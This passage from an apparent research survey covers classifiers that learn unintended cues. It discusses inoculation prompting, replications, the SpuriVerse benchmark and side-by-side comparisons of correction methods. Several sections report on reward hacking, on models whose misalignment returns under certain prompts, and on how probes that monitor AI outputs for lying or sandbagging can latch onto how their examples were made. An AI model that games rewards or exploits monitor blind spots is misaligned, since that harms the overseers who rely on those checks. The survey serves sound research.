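Results also varied between fine-tuning runs. When two features were about equally strong, roughly 40 percent of the runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost every passage. In other cases, a second run on the same data produced a model that had learned the other feature.

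People designed the experiments, but AI agents carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researchers worry most about the generated passages, of which they read only a sample. They think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong, but give the overall account about an 80 percent chance of being right. The results for probes deserve more confidence than those for fine-tuning, because the calculation predicts them independently. The ranking may not hold for data with many cues, since probes and fine-tuned models agreed less when the researchers correlated six features at once.

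### Telling the model to use the cue

In *inoculation prompting*, the training prompt tells the model to use the unintended cue instead of naming the intended feature, and the developer removes this instruction after training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tests the method on four tasks, one of which is classification with an unintended cue.

Llama 3 8B Instruct was fine-tuned to predict the sentiment of restaurant reviews on a scale from 0 to 4. Each review came with a list of the subjects it mentioned, such as food or ambiance. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and all others had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test data had the opposite correlation, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly. One of the training instructions was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews."

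When tested without this sentence, the inoculated model was much more accurate than one trained on the same reviews with a neutral prompt. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Each result is an average over at least ten training runs. The researchers found a similar benefit when the cue was food and the prompt didn't list subjects, a setup closer to most real data.

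The control instructions had the same form but named a different property. One was the claim that reviews in the "shoe size" category have higher sentiment, and another was the same claim about food. These did much worse, so the benefit didn't come merely from adding a strange sentence during training and removing it later. Among the instructions about ambiance, stating the correlation worked better than telling the model to give such reviews a higher score.

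Wichers and colleagues explain the effect by what the model still has to learn. If the instruction already makes the model use the cue, the cue explains part of the training labels without any change to the model's parameters, so training has less reason to make the cue part of the model's default behaviour. They express this with a simple formula. Let T₀ be how strongly the untrained model shows an unwanted trait under an ordinary prompt, Tₛ how strongly it does so with the instruction, and T* how strongly the training answers show it. After inoculated training, the trait under an ordinary prompt is

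T₀ + k(T* − Tₛ),

where k is the fraction of the change that carries over when the instruction is gone. Suppose that T₀ is 10, T* is 90 and k is 0.9. Ordinary training would raise the trait to 90. With an instruction that already brings it to 80, the result is 10 + 0.9 × 10 = 19, but with one that brings it only to 30, the result is 64.

The formula suggests choosing the instruction that makes the untrained model rely most on the cue. For the restaurant reviews, the researchers measured this reliance as the untrained model's accuracy on data with the training correlation minus its accuracy on data with the reversed one. Across the instructions they tried, the correlation between this difference and accuracy after training was 0.90. They report correlations between 0.57 and 0.69 for three other tasks.

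Inoculation can also suppress what the model should learn. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, the training answers were both empathetic and playful. An instruction to be playful kept the model from learning both playfulness and empathy, because the model's playful answers already tended to be empathetic.

This is a serious problem for classifiers whose cue matches the label in every training example. If the prompt instructs the model to answer "waterbird" whenever the background is water, a model that follows this instruction gets every training label right without learning anything about birds. The restaurant reviews avoid the problem because the ambiance cue only narrows the score to 3 or 4, so the model still has to use the review to choose between them. The good result for sentiment may therefore not extend to tasks with two classes.

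### Replications and side effects

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated or extended seven inoculation experiments, most of them about a chatbot's style or conduct. They did not include the one on restaurant reviews. They suspected that a model can learn to show a trait only when a particular sentence is in the prompt, whatever that sentence means, so they trained some models with irrelevant facts in the prompt, such as one about the rotation of Venus.

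In most of the seven, the irrelevant prompts weakened at least some of the traits once the researchers removed the prompts, occasionally as much as real inoculation prompts did. Inoculation prompts also often weakened the trait the model was supposed to keep. Replacing the one fixed sentence with thousands of rephrasings restored the wanted trait, but usually some of the unwanted one too. Riché and Warncke still think that when inoculation works well, it acts mainly on the unwanted trait. They trained only one model per condition, so single comparisons are uncertain.

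One of Riché and Warncke's results is hard to reconcile with earlier work. In a separate 2025 paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the model was instructed to speak Spanish during training, it learned to use capitals but answered in English afterwards. In Riché and Warncke's version, the fixed instruction suppressed both traits. The restaurant-review experiment is less open to this criticism than most, because it included controls with food and shoe size.

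An inoculated model may still use the cue under some prompts. Wichers and colleagues found that their sentiment classifier became less accurate when the test prompt contained the training instruction. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots trained on bad behaviour such as writing insecure code. Inoculation prevented wider misbehaviour under ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour could return under harmless prompts similar in form to the training instruction, even if they meant the opposite. This effect was weaker when the model had written the training answers itself or when the data included its reasoning. These results suggest measuring a classifier's reliance on the cue under several prompts, including an instruction to ignore the cue.

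Other reports concern how specific the instruction must be. *how hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a dataset of realistic *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Simple instructions failed, and the only one that worked reused much of the prompt that had generated the data. Alex Mallen, who worked on the experiments with Wichers, notes in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that general instructions work well in reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, while fine-tuning on fixed examples needs quite specific ones. Classifiers are normally trained on fixed examples, so the developer has to know the cue in some detail.

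Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don’t Inoculate Everything*, blame some of the side effects on giving every training example the same instruction, and propose a variant that doesn't. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, replace the instruction with a small set of additional parameters:

1. Train an adapter, a small add-on to the model's weights, on data that show only the unwanted trait.
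2. Freeze this adapter and leave it attached while a second adapter learns the task from the flawed data.
3. Discard the first adapter and use only the second.

The adapter works even if no prompt can elicit the trait. In one test, a model was trained on French answers written in a cipher that it could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher, but with the adapter it learned French without reliably learning the cipher. Across nine such tests, adapters had better observed trade-offs between suppressing one trait and keeping the other than prompts and several other methods, including concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes a concept from the activations during training. However, the confidence intervals are wide, and none of the tests involved a classifier. For a classifier, the obvious equivalent would be an adapter trained to predict labels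 from the background alone, but it would leave the same problem as a prompt if the background explained every label.

### Instructions given only in use

Adding an instruction after training is easier, since the developer can do it at any time, but it made little difference in the restaurant experiment. Telling an ordinarily trained model that reviews can have any score from 0 to 4 "regardless of category" recovered far less accuracy than even the worst inoculation instruction.

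The best evidence on models not fine-tuned on the task comes from SpuriVerse, a benchmark for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from 11,225 multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out errors that an unintended cue could explain, such as answering that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella in sunshine. To check each one, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it, and kept the question only if the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. This left 124 questions.

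All 15 models in the study scored lower on the original photographs than the 40.7 percent expected from guessing. The best scored 37.9 percent, although most of the models scored between 70 and 85 percent on ordinary questions from the same sources. The scores are low partly because every photograph was selected from those GPT-4o had got wrong. The generated images were also easier, and models scored up to 51.5 percent on them.

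Yang and colleagues then tried two instructions. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they warned it that the image might contain misleading features, and told it to describe those features and then answer without relying on them.

| Model | Instruction | Photographs with a misleading cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 16.1% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o | Step by step | 25.0% | 77.7% |
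| GPT-4o | Warning | 41.9% | 78.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | None | 35.5% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Step by step | 33.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | Warning | 50.0% | 69.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 37.9% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Step by step | 37.9% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Warning | 51.6% | 72.2% |

The warning raised accuracy by 14 to 26 points and lowered it on ordinary questions by at most 2 points, so it is worth trying. Even with the warning, the models were wrong on about half of the photographs or more. The warning did not name the cue, but a developer who has audited a classifier could write one that does. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are not estimates for current models.

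Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained the models on the generated images for some of the cues and tested them on photographs with other cues. Accuracy rose from 35.2 to 78.4 percent for the Qwen model and from 41.6 to 80.0 percent for the Llama model. On ordinary questions, accuracy fell from 81.2 to 67.2 percent for Qwen and from 73.4 to 56.8 percent for Llama. Yang and colleagues take this drop to mean that the models need such cues for their normal performance. But the most obvious answer was wrong in every training image, so the models may have learned to avoid obvious answers, which would make obviousness a new unintended cue. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data reduced both the gain on photographs with other cues and the loss on ordinary questions.

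### Classifiers that monitor AI outputs

Some developers use classifiers to check the output of AI systems for lies, harmful advice or sycophancy. Probes are attractive for this because they reuse activations the system already computes. The feature-strength study is a reason for caution, because the properties such a monitor should detect were among the weakest features measured. For probes, lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom of the ranking at every layer, while harmfulness and refusal varied more in rank in the middle layers.

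Training data for a monitor are also likely to contain a stronger cue. Real examples of a model lying or deliberately underperforming are rare, so developers often produce them with special prompts or other models. A probe may then learn to recognise how the examples were made. Natural examples can have the same problem. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary test questions, but 8.7 percent of its replies to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. If a developer collected this model's bad answers to train a monitor, nearly all of them would be about the sea, and the monitor could learn the topic instead of the harm.

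The test from the start of this section can reveal the mistake, which a held-out set from the same source would miss. It uses all four combinations of the property and the suspected cue, such as honest and dishonest answers in both an emotional and a flat tone. The developer can run the same passages through a reward model, a classifier that scores a language model's answers during training. In an earlier round of the feature-strength experiments, which used 21 features, reward models trained on preferences in which quality was correlated with style favoured the same stylistic features as the other classifiers.

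A larger model may help. Fine-tuning a model with 27 billion parameters made all the safety-related features stronger than they were on the small model, with a large increase for harmfulness and smaller ones for the rest. On this model, naming the intended feature worked well even for lying. The lying feature may be weak on the small model partly because that model knows too little to recognise some false claims. Probes on the larger model improved less. If the training data contain a cue that the developer can't remove, a fine-tuned monitor with an explicit instruction therefore looks easier to correct than a probe, though it costs more to run.

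## Choosing a method: what side-by-side comparisons show

Most published results for a correction method come from the people who proposed it, and each team picks its own datasets, networks and tuning. Choosing between methods requires testing them all on the same data. Two comparisons from 2026 do this, one on very small image datasets and one on medical images. In both, the methods' results differed greatly, whereas in several older comparisons ordinary training did about as well as the alternatives.

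### Five methods and eight conflicting images

Delzer and Bender tested five corrections on five image datasets. The tasks, with the unintended cue in parentheses, were to judge the brightness of a small square (the background's brightness), whether a face is smiling (a watermark), whether hair is blond (gender), whether tissue from Camelyon17 contains cancer (the hospital's colour cast) and how mature an ovarian follicle is (its size).

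Every dataset except the follicle dataset has two versions. In the two-sided version, the cue conflicts with the label in 2 percent of each class. In the one-sided version, one class has the cue in half of its images and the other in 2 percent. Each version has 800 training images, so a rare group has 8. The follicle dataset is larger, and its smallest group has 93 training images.

For each dataset, every method was used to correct the same ResNet-18, trained from random weights. Group DRO and deep feature reweighting give the small groups more influence, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC act on the cue's concept vector, and Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation adds edited images labelled by a teacher. All methods except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation used true group labels. The table shows the average of the four group accuracies in percent.

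| Test | No correction | Deep feature reweighting | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 83.9 |
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 78.6 | 79.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 73.9 | 77.1 | 85.2 | 92.4 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | 58.2 | 64.0 | 65.6 | 80.5 | 86.6 |
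| Blond, two-sided | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 74.4 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 78.6 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, two-sided | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 72.1 | 81.3 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 81.8 | 81.0 | 81.5 | 75.1 | 75.4 |

Counterfactual distillation did best in six of the nine tests and averaged 84.1 percent, ahead of RR-ClArC at 78.9. Its lead was smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it averaged 63.4 percent and RR-ClArC averaged 60.5. The uncorrected networks averaged 22.3 percent on that measure.

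The method that did best overall did poorly on the tissue images, where the cue comes from the hospital. In the one-sided version, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1 to 36.2 percent, while Group DRO raised accuracy to 75.6 percent. Delzer and Bender looked at the edited images but could not find the fault, because judging whether such an edit is realistic takes an expert. A developer who pools data from several hospitals therefore shouldn't assume that the best method overall will also be the best for that data.

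Bender devised counterfactual distillation, and the two researchers had already published on it together, so this comparison is not an independent test of the method. The teacher was a network trained on data with groups of equal size, which gave the method information that the others lacked. But counterfactual distillation ran mostly on default settings, because a wide search for better ones would have taken too many resources, while both ClArC methods got an extensive search.

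Deep feature reweighting was also at a disadvantage. It is meant to retrain the last layer on held-out images, but here it used 32 training images. In most tests the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the weights barely changed. On the follicles, the method had 372 images, of which the network initially classified only 81.6 percent correctly, and the method came second.

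The last layer is probably a suitable place to correct a simple cue such as background brightness, although Delzer and Bender suggest that it may not be. In their own experiments, counterfactual distillation also changed only the last layer, yet it reached 94.5 percent on the two-sided squares, where deep feature reweighting reached 52.1. The representation must therefore have contained the brightness of the square, and deep feature reweighting lacked new conflicting images.

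The researchers then replaced the true group labels with labels found by clustering attribution maps. This worked well enough in only five of the nine tests. On those five, the average fell from 79.1 to 75.8 percent for RR-ClArC, from 77.6 to 74.3 for P-ClArC, from 71.0 to 70.2 for Group DRO, and from 69.6 to 65.7 for deep feature reweighting.

RR-ClArC's scores changed the most on individual tests when the found labels replaced the true ones. On the follicles, its score fell from 79.8 to 68.8 percent, below that of the uncorrected network. On the two-sided squares, it rose from 79.6 to 86.8 percent, even though the two sets of labels were almost identical. Since such a small difference in labels can change a score by 7 points, many of the smaller gaps in the table may be due to chance.

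### Choosing settings with two images per group

Much of this chance comes from model selection. Settings for the methods that use group labels were chosen by average group accuracy on the validation set. Classifying one image differently in a rare group of two changes that average by 12.5 points, compared with about a quarter of a point in a group of 98.

A wide search makes this worse. In the two-sided datasets, four validation images conflict with the cue. A network that gets such images right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right. A search over 100 such networks should produce about six with a perfect score on the rare groups, and the developer could not tell them from a good network. Networks from one search resemble each other, so the true number may differ, but the problem grows with the size of the search.

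Delzer and Bender repeatedly found that the settings chosen during tuning were not the ones that did best on the test set. For P-ClArC on the one-sided hair data, correcting the activations after layer 1 gave the best validation accuracy, but correcting them after layer 6 gave the best test result. On the follicle data, their search chose a concept vector from a linear probe, which scored 76.6 percent on the test set. A vector based on covariance, with the same other settings, would have scored 81.1 percent.

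RR-ClArC has more settings, and its penalty strength alone ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. With found labels on the smiling faces, the 20 networks with the highest validation scores had widely different test scores. The network ranked twelfth nearly matched the best result with true labels, so training had produced a good network that selection by validation score missed. With found labels on the follicles, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random.

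Group DRO and deep feature reweighting have few settings to tune, which probably made Group DRO's results steadier. For a developer with a handful of conflicting validation images, a method with one setting can therefore be a better choice than a method with five that could perform better if tuned well.

### Rebalancing and dependence penalties

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used more data. They trained networks on three tasks, each with a cue that agreed with the label in 95 percent of the training images. The tasks were to sort handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, with stroke thickness as the cue; to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the cue; and to find drusen, a kind of deposit, in scans of the retina, with an artificial noise pattern as the cue. They tested each network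 on the dataset's own test images, on a balanced set and on a reversed set in which the cue and label disagreed in 95 percent of the images.

Most of their methods split the representation into two parts, z₁ and z₂. One linear layer predicts the label from z₁ and another predicts the cue from z₂. Training minimises

½ (loss on the label + loss on the cue) + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where D measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. The aim is to collect the cue in z₂ and keep it out of z₁.

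*Distance correlation* is one choice for D. For a batch of images, it computes the distance between every pair of images in z₁ and in z₂, subtracts the row and column averages from each table of distances, and correlates the two tables. It is zero only if z₁ and z₂ are independent, so it also detects non-linear links. For example, suppose four images have z₁ values of −2, 2, 0 and 0, and z₂ values of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The ordinary correlation is 0, but the distance correlation is 0.67.

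*Mutual information* is another choice. Estimating it requires an extra network T, trained to give high scores to matched pairs (z₁ and z₂ from the same image) and low scores to shuffled pairs. The estimate is the mean of T over matched pairs minus the logarithm of the mean of e^T over shuffled pairs. The better T distinguishes matched pairs from shuffled ones, the higher the estimate and the larger the penalty.

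The table gives the AUC on the reversed test sets. The last column shows how accurately a nearest-neighbour probe predicted the patient's sex from z₁ on the X-rays. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Training | Digits | X-rays | Retina scans | Sex read from z₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
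| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Mutual information and rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 50% |

Distance correlation did little for the X-rays until the researchers also rebalanced the data. A likely reason is that accurate prediction conflicts with a low penalty when the data are biased. Even if z₁ predicted the label perfectly and z₂ predicted the cue perfectly, the two would agree in 95 percent of the images and so be penalized. Rebalancing removes this conflict. But the conflict can't be the whole explanation, because the mutual-information penalty worked without rebalancing. That penalty took 52 minutes on the X-rays, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

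Müller and Berens recommend combining rebalancing with distance correlation, a method they had helped propose earlier. On the X-rays, the combination did not measurably improve accuracy over rebalancing alone, since scores varied by 4 or 5 points between training runs. The gain on the retina scans looks larger but is also uncertain, because the scores for rebalancing alone varied by 9 points. The combination has a clearer advantage in hiding the cue, so it is most useful when nobody should be able to read the cue from the representation. In these experiments, each part of the representation held only two numbers, and larger representations may be harder to separate.

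Another penalty, maximum mean discrepancy, did poorly. With rebalancing, the probe could still predict stroke thickness from z₁ with 98 percent accuracy. Müller and Berens suspect that the measure is too sensitive to how the features are distributed. A simpler possible cause is that their formula is lowest when z₁ and z₂ have the same distribution, which is true of identical copies, so the penalty doesn't discourage z₁ from copying z₂.

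### Why older comparisons found smaller differences

Delzer and Bender cite earlier benchmark suites, including those by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) and by Yang and others (2023). These often gave mixed results, and ordinary training sometimes matched or beat the special methods. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that one special method, Just Train Twice, was less than a point ahead of ordinary training once both had the same amount of tuning.

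The strength of the correlation probably explains part of the disagreement. Müller and Berens varied it and measured how much each method improved on ordinary training when tested on the reversed test set. On the digits, no method gained much when the cue matched the label in 85 percent of the images or fewer. Most gained 5 to 10 points at 95 percent, and the best gained 25 to 30 at 98 percent. On the retina scans, gains began at 90 to 93 percent and reached 40 to 50 points at 98 percent. On the X-rays, several methods already helped at 70 to 85 percent, so there is no general threshold below which a developer can ignore a cue.

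Studies on Camelyon17 show the same contrast. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) reports that all the methods tested performed similarly on the standard version once properly tuned. On the two-sided version, where the hospital predicts the label in 98 percent of the images, corrections raised the average group accuracy from 55.3 percent to as much as 81.3 percent.

The number of conflicting examples also matters. Rebalancing works well when there are hundreds of them but does little when there are only eight and the network has already memorised them. Edited images, by contrast, add information that the training set does not contain.

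Tuning can make the gains over ordinary training look smaller or larger. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues used group-labelled validation data to tune ordinary training, which gave them a strong baseline. Delzer and Bender chose their uncorrected networks by ordinary validation accuracy, which favours networks that use the cue. Both 2026 comparisons trained from random weights, so a developer who starts from a good pretrained network may see smaller gains.

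Of these explanations, only the one about correlation strength has direct experimental support. The others rest on comparing studies that differ in many ways.

### When a cue may be worth using

All these comparisons assume that the classifier should ignore the cue. Eastwood and colleagues object that ignoring it wastes information. A cue whose link to the label changes between settings may still predict the label well within each one, and that link could be re-estimated in each setting where the classifier is used.

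Suppose that the shape of a digit gives the right class 75 percent of the time in every setting. Red digits mostly belonged to class 1 in training, but in the new setting only 10 percent of them do. A classifier that ignores colour scores 75 percent. One that knew the new meaning of the colours could score 90. The method finds this meaning without any labels from the new setting:

1. In training, learn a classifier on *stable* features, whose link to the label is the same in all training settings, and separately extract the unstable ones.
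2. In the new setting, let the stable classifier label a collection of new images. These *pseudo-labels* will contain errors.
3. Train a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features alone.
4. Correct its output for the errors in the pseudo-labels.
5. Add the log-odds from both classifiers, and subtract the log-odds of the class's overall frequency.

The correction in step 4 is

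P(class 1 | cue) = (P(pseudo-label 1 | cue) + a₀ − 1) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1),

where a₀ and a₁ are the shares of class 0 and class 1 that get the right pseudo-label. In the example, both are 0.75, and 30 percent of the red digits get pseudo-label 1. The formula gives (0.30 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.1, which is the true share. The stable classifier only has to be better than guessing. A weaker one makes the denominator smaller and the estimate noisier, so it needs more unlabelled images.

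Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this leads to the best possible classifier for the new setting if there is enough unlabelled data. The main condition is that the stable and unstable features are independent among images of the same class in the same setting. Hospital data could easily violate this. For example, if a hospital uses a portable scanner for its sickest pneumonia patients, images from that scanner will tend to show more severe signs in the lungs. The stable classifier's probabilities must also be accurate, and the researchers think that getting such a classifier may be the greatest practical difficulty.

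In a simulation with the same accuracies as the example, ordinary training reached 9.9 percent accuracy in the new setting, compared with 74.9 percent for a method restricted to stable features and 89.2 percent for the adapted classifier. The adapted classifier also reached 88.6 percent in a simulation that violated the independence condition. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches in which each style served in turn as the new setting, adapting raised accuracy by only 2 to 3 points.

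The higher average accuracy can come with many more errors on the exceptions. In the digit example, the colour is more reliable than the shape, so the classifier with the best average follows the colour whenever the two disagree. It gets every digit with an unusual colour wrong, while the classifier that uses only shape gets 75 percent of them right. Re-estimating a cue therefore suits a developer who cares about average accuracy in each setting and objects to the cue only because it is unstable. It is a poor choice if the exceptions are patients or members of a minority group, who would be subject to all the errors.

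### Matching the method to the available resources

It makes sense to try rebalancing and retraining the last layer first, since they take little effort, have few settings, and work well when there are plenty of conflicting examples. Methods that need a concept vector or a generator become more attractive when such examples are scarce. Real conflicting examples are still worth collecting and keeping out of training, because most of the checks below depend on them.

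| What the developer has | Method it permits | Main risk | Check to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels for the training data and many conflicting examples | Subsampling by group or Group DRO | The network memorises the small groups | Accuracy and group size for each group on held-out data |
| A held-out set with group labels and conflicting examples | Retraining the last layer on balanced data | The representation lacks the intended feature, or the set is too small | Accuracy on further conflicting examples not used for retraining |
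| Group labels, and a need to hide the cue | Rebalancing with a dependence penalty | The cue survives in a form that the penalty misses | New linear and non-linear probes on balanced data |
| Images labelled for the cue, giving a concept vector | RR-ClArC, or conditional suppression | The vector also contains the intended feature | Edits of the cue alone, and accuracy on images without the cue |
| A generator of realistic edits and a reliable teacher | Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation | Edits change the intended feature, or the teacher mislabels them | A second expert's labels for a sample of edits, and a test on real conflicting images |
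| Unlabelled images that break the link between cue and label | Training several heads to disagree | The heads separate two cues, and neither uses the intended feature | Labels for images on which the heads disagree |
| A language model that follows instructions | Fine-tuning with a prompt that names the intended feature | The model still uses the cue, or does so under other prompts | All combinations of feature and cue, under several prompts |
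| A stable classifier and unlabelled data from each new setting | Re-estimating the cue's meaning | Errors fall on the exceptions | Group accuracies on a labelled sample from the new setting |
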